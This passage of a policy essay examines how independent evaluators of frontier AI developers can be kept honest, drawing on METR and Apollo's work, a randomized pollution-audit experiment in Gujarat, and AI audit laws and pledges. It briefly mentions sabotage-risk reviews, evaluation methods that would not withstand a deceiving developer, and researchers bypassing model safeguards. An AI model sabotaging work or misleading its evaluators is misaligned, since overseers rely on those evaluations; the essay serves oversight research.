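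The explanation is reasonable, because any careful author cuts weak and irrelevant claims, but readers can't tell whether METR would also have cut an equally weak claim that was favorable to a company. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, because someone deciding which company to regulate first, or to work for, would want to know which had the worst monitoring.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is harsher, concluding that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar connections might have to withdraw from an audit.

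Gyges wrote in September 2026, before METR published its conclusion that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. That publication is evidence that METR can disagree with the company in public. It doesn't refute the point about authority, because Anthropic allowed the disagreement, broadly accepted the result and kept the power to end METR's access.

Short deadlines also limit what evaluators can report. METR gave OpenAI its interim report on GPT-5 six days before it published the final one, and OpenAI's 14-day limit on the gpt-oss recommendations ruled out longer experiments. An evaluator with too little time can end up with nothing to report, even if it is free to publish. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are an improvement, although it may be unable to use some of that time well because its access is narrower.

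Evaluators also depend on what the company tells them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, it had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to deceive it. Employee-like access should help, because an evaluator who doubts an answer can check internal records or ask another employee, although the company still produces those records.

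Secrecy within the evaluator's own organization can make misunderstandings harder to catch. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, and developers would be unlikely to share their models without it. But it leaves fewer colleagues who can correct a researcher who has misunderstood a company's answer.

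### The clauses that matter most

The most valuable term for an evaluator is the right to publish its overall conclusion, in its own words, without the developer's permission. A developer almost never has a legitimate reason to suppress the finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold. It may need to protect customers' personal data, legal advice or trade secrets, and everyone has an interest in keeping instructions for making weapons unpublished. A contract can include a short list of what the developer may remove and a deadline for removing it. Publishing faults in a model's safeguards immediately would help attackers, so the contract can delay publication long enough for a repair. The delay should be fixed so that the developer can't hide the faults permanently to protect its reputation.

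The evaluator should also be free to describe the terms it works under, the access it was refused and the importance of anything missing from its report. This would reveal very little of the developer's confidential information. Apollo's complaint about OpenAI revealed no details of any model, but it changed how people should read what Apollo publishes next.

The public also needs to know that an evaluation has started. Otherwise a company can withdraw silently, without having to explain why, and that can make every other protection in the contract useless. Requiring this disclosure may mean that fewer companies volunteer, and METR may have been right not to require it for a first experiment.

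Even a well-drafted contract cannot resolve the hardest conflict, which arises when the evidence is itself a trade secret, as in METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration. The contract can let the evaluator say that the evidence exists and that the conclusion depends on it, but readers must still trust the evaluator about what the evidence shows.

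## Would a different payer or a legal duty protect evaluators better than a contract?

Even the best contract lets the developer choose its evaluator and pick a different one next time. Someone other than the developer could choose and pay the evaluator, or a law could require the developer to accept an evaluation and publish the result. The best evidence on the first idea comes from a randomized experiment that economists ran with factories in western India.

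### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The court that created the scheme added safeguards against this conflict of interest. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

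The safeguards failed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

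Working with the regulator, the economists took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest carried on as before. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
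- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the college engineers also made surprise checks on a sample of plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits reported a reading within the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low one. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80%.

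The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

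Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and still found the improvement. The same firm reported more truthfully about plants that somebody else had assigned to it than about its own paying clients, which weakens the case for vouching for an evaluator by pointing to its integrity.

### Which of the four changes worked?

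The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing the changes separately and in every combination would take 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If the only change were random assignment, a factory could still pay its auditor on the side. Repeat readings would be a weak deterrent if factories could still choose lenient auditors, and an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Some evidence, though not from the random assignment itself, suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own in the second year. The study does not prove that paying auditors from a central pool makes them honest by itself.

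The package would also be harder to introduce in frontier AI. The college engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same methods. If the developer gave a second team the same version of an AI model, the team could repeat the model's score on a fixed set of questions in much the same way, but it would find it harder to repeat METR's judgement that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which not all of METR's staff shared. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 active firms in the experiment's first year, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and not all of them could do every job.

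Random assignment would still address a problem that charitable funding does not, because an evaluator such as METR could no longer lose its next invitation by writing a harsh report.

### Company money and drug trials

No comparable experiment exists for medicine, but researchers have compared thousands of company-funded studies with other studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known review of these comparisons, done for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It draws on 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

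*More reasons to question drug-funded research*, in The Medical Republic, summarises a review which found that company-funded studies were 27% more likely than independently funded ones to report that a product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of independently funded studies were favourable on each measure, the company-funded figures would be about 64% and 67%. The review found no apparent difference in how studies reported harms.

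These figures do not prove that sponsors altered anyone's results. A company may pay for trials only of its most promising products, while a public funder tests whatever doctors are already using, so the company's trials would come out better even if nobody interfered. A sponsor can also choose a flattering question, for example by comparing its drug with a weak dose of a rival. Medical Xpress (2017) lists the ways sponsors can influence an outcome, including selective reporting and "spin" but also the framing of questions and the design of the study, which are settled before there are any results. Flint Laboratories approached Betty Dong when it expected her study to favour Synthroid. If it had been right, her study would have added to the association without any misconduct.

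Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks on a trial's quality could not explain the gap. Careless research is therefore an unlikely cause, but their conclusion does not show how much of the gap comes from choosing good drugs, choosing easy questions or hiding bad results.

They also found that conclusions agreed with results only 0.83 times as often in company-funded studies as in other studies. If 90% of the other studies drew conclusions that fitted their data, about 75% of company-funded studies would. If companies back promising drugs, their studies should get better results, but that should not make authors describe those results less accurately. The gap looks like reframing, though the estimate rests on six papers and its 95% confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.98, comes close to 1, which would mean no difference.

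### What the law requires of AI developers

Gujarat's factories already had a legal duty to commission an audit and could face closure if they did not. Even so, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. When factories filed audits under the old system, the auditors they had chosen often reported false readings. A legal duty to hire an auditor is not enough if the company picks the auditor and nobody checks the work.

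Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California, New York and the European Union have generally relied on frontier AI developers to assess and disclose their own risks, while Illinois has added independent verification.

The Illinois law, SB 315, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power. From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent third party with expertise in frontier model safety to audit them every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each failure and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency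 management agency and attorney general.

This improves on a private contract, because a developer cannot legally suppress an auditor's finding that it broke the rules. But the developer still chooses the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The developer also publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report, and Levi and colleagues mention no right for the auditor to tell readers whether the redactions matter. If the state receives only that version, its officials can judge the redactions no better than the public can.

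The audit is also mainly about compliance. The law requires a developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, and to follow it. If the framework relies on an easy test for dangerous biology and the developer runs the test as promised, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance even though the test revealed very little about the danger.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The law also protects "covered employees" who disclose violations, but that term does not obviously include an outside auditor's staff.

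California's SB 53 lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can satisfy this duty, and the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public therefore learns how much outside evaluators were involved, but the developer does not have to publish what they wrote. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by subjecting developers' safeguards to third-party auditing before a model's release, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but Governor Gavin Newsom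 vetoed it.

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring an evaluation of the model itself. Developers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to test those models themselves and to have qualified outsiders test them too. The developers choose the evaluators and report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The public is entitled at most to a summary, with sensitive material removed.

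### The White House accord

The most prominent promises about auditors were made to the president by six American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They agreed to put internal controls on their models, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

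President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor hired on time could start a month before there are any standards to check.

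An auditor involved early could help write those standards, but would then be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this conflict and complains that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different rigour. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and might gain from strict rules about who can do them. Under the accord, a company could hire a consultancy that depends on its business, limit it to a few easy questions and send the report only to its own board.

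| Rule or pledge | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who gets the evaluator's report? | Must adverse findings be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The state and the public, in a redacted copy | Yes, if they concern compliance, subject to redaction |
| California SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | No duty to release it | The developer must summarise its own risk assessments |
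| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit required | No audit findings to publish |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Mainly the AI Office | At most in a summary |
| White House accord | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | No |

None of these arrangements takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, which was the first thing the Gujarat experiment changed.

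At the signing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said ways to address the risks were "still under discussion". In November 2026 he outlined much tougher legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. For evaluators, the waiting period might be as valuable as the legal duty, since they had only a week or two to produce each of several reports on OpenAI's models. If a government could stop a training run, evaluators' warnings would reach someone able to act on them, as honest pollution readings did in Gujarat.

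### Testing a model without an invitation

Researchers can avoid a developer's evaluation contract by testing a public model on their own. They don't sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the developer has no contractual right to review their findings. But they still have to accept the developer's terms of service, which may forbid the test. A researcher who tries to bypass a model's safeguards to see whether it would help with an attack can lose their account or face legal action.

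*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a summary of that work by the same authors, adds that companies have sometimes suspended researchers for reporting flaws. Many prominent developers promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but more than a year later they had kept that promise unevenly.

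The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a commitment not to sue or ban people who test a model in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in an open letter in March 2024. Security researchers who test ordinary software already have similar protection through company promises, established rules for disclosing flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly extend this protection to research on bias, discrimination and harmful outputs, which might otherwise not be covered.

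A safe harbour needs a workable definition of good faith, because an attacker caught probing a model could claim to be doing research. It also needs a procedure for reporting flaws. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that a fault in a model's programming interface can affect every business that builds on the model, and that it is unclear whom the finder should tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a coordinated disclosure system for AI flaws, adapted from the one for software.

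Uninvited testers cannot see internal logs or unreleased models, so they could not have discovered Anthropic's miscounted survey answer or tested the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo advised against releasing. But a safe harbour would help invited evaluators too, because a developer that withdrew their early access could not also shut them out of its public models.

### Arguments against compulsory audits

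Desai accepts that an expensive audit process could shut out smaller companies. That concern is a weak argument against the Illinois law, which requires audits only of companies with over half a billion dollars in revenue, though the state may also charge those companies for running the scheme. It would be a much stronger argument against requiring the same audit of every start-up that adapts a model.

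The shortage of auditors is more serious. Desai says the work needs people who understand how models behave and people who understand controls and evidence, and that experience in one field does not qualify someone to assess everything in the other. If a law creates demand faster than auditors can be trained, large consultancies may fill the gap with staff who know little about AI. Illinois has allowed almost 18 months between signing the law and the first audits, which helps. The EU excuses developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator, but this rewards a half-hearted search unless the AI Office checks how hard they looked. Qualified auditors also need good incentives. Gujarat required audit teams to include people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, but the teams still filed false reports.

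Each outsider with access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of a leak. Developers can reduce this risk by making auditors work on company premises and equipment, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. Developers already trust some outsiders with sensitive material when it suits them, so the risk of leaks is a much more convincing reason to control how auditors work than to keep them out.

Audits can also become a formality. The Gujarat regulator thought so little of the audits that it barely reviewed them, and factories sued unsuccessfully to abolish the requirement on the ground that nobody followed up the reports. An empty audit may be worse than none if it reassures people. Yet the same system began to produce far more accurate reports once the researchers changed who chose the auditors, how they were paid and whether anyone checked their readings. An AI regulator could introduce checks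 without waiting for the other two changes, by sending a second team to repeat a sample of each auditor's tests.

### Should evidence come before audits?

A deeper objection is that the methods for auditing AI's most serious dangers are immature. Cotra agrees but supports outside scrutiny, and wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first. That evidence could inform shared technical standards, and auditors could later check whether companies met them.

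In the meantime, evaluators would work more like scientists than accountants. They would form hypotheses about what might go wrong, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. Cotra expects three benefits. Competing companies find it legally and socially difficult to exchange details in private, so public reports are the main way they learn from one another. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less than company staff from moving fast, could join the argument. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

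The last benefit resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat. An evaluator who must show the data and method knows that another expert may find a mistake. But publication is a weaker check than a fresh measurement, because readers see only what the evaluator chose to collect and the company let it publish. METR's August 2026 investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which Cotra considers a fairly successful example, included an appendix on methods but not the team's prompts or code.

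Scientific norms cannot make a company release evidence it regards as a trade secret, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study showed, so a legal duty may be necessary here as well. The duty would be more like the laws that make drug companies post their trial results than like an audit, and legislators would have to decide which secrets a developer could still withhold.

Cotra's order of events also need not apply to everything an auditor might check. Even without a settled science of AI risk, an auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported an incident within the legal deadline or described its private conclusions accurately in public. METR checked the last of these when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Auditors could start on such questions now, provided that nobody presents a clean result as proof that a model is safe.
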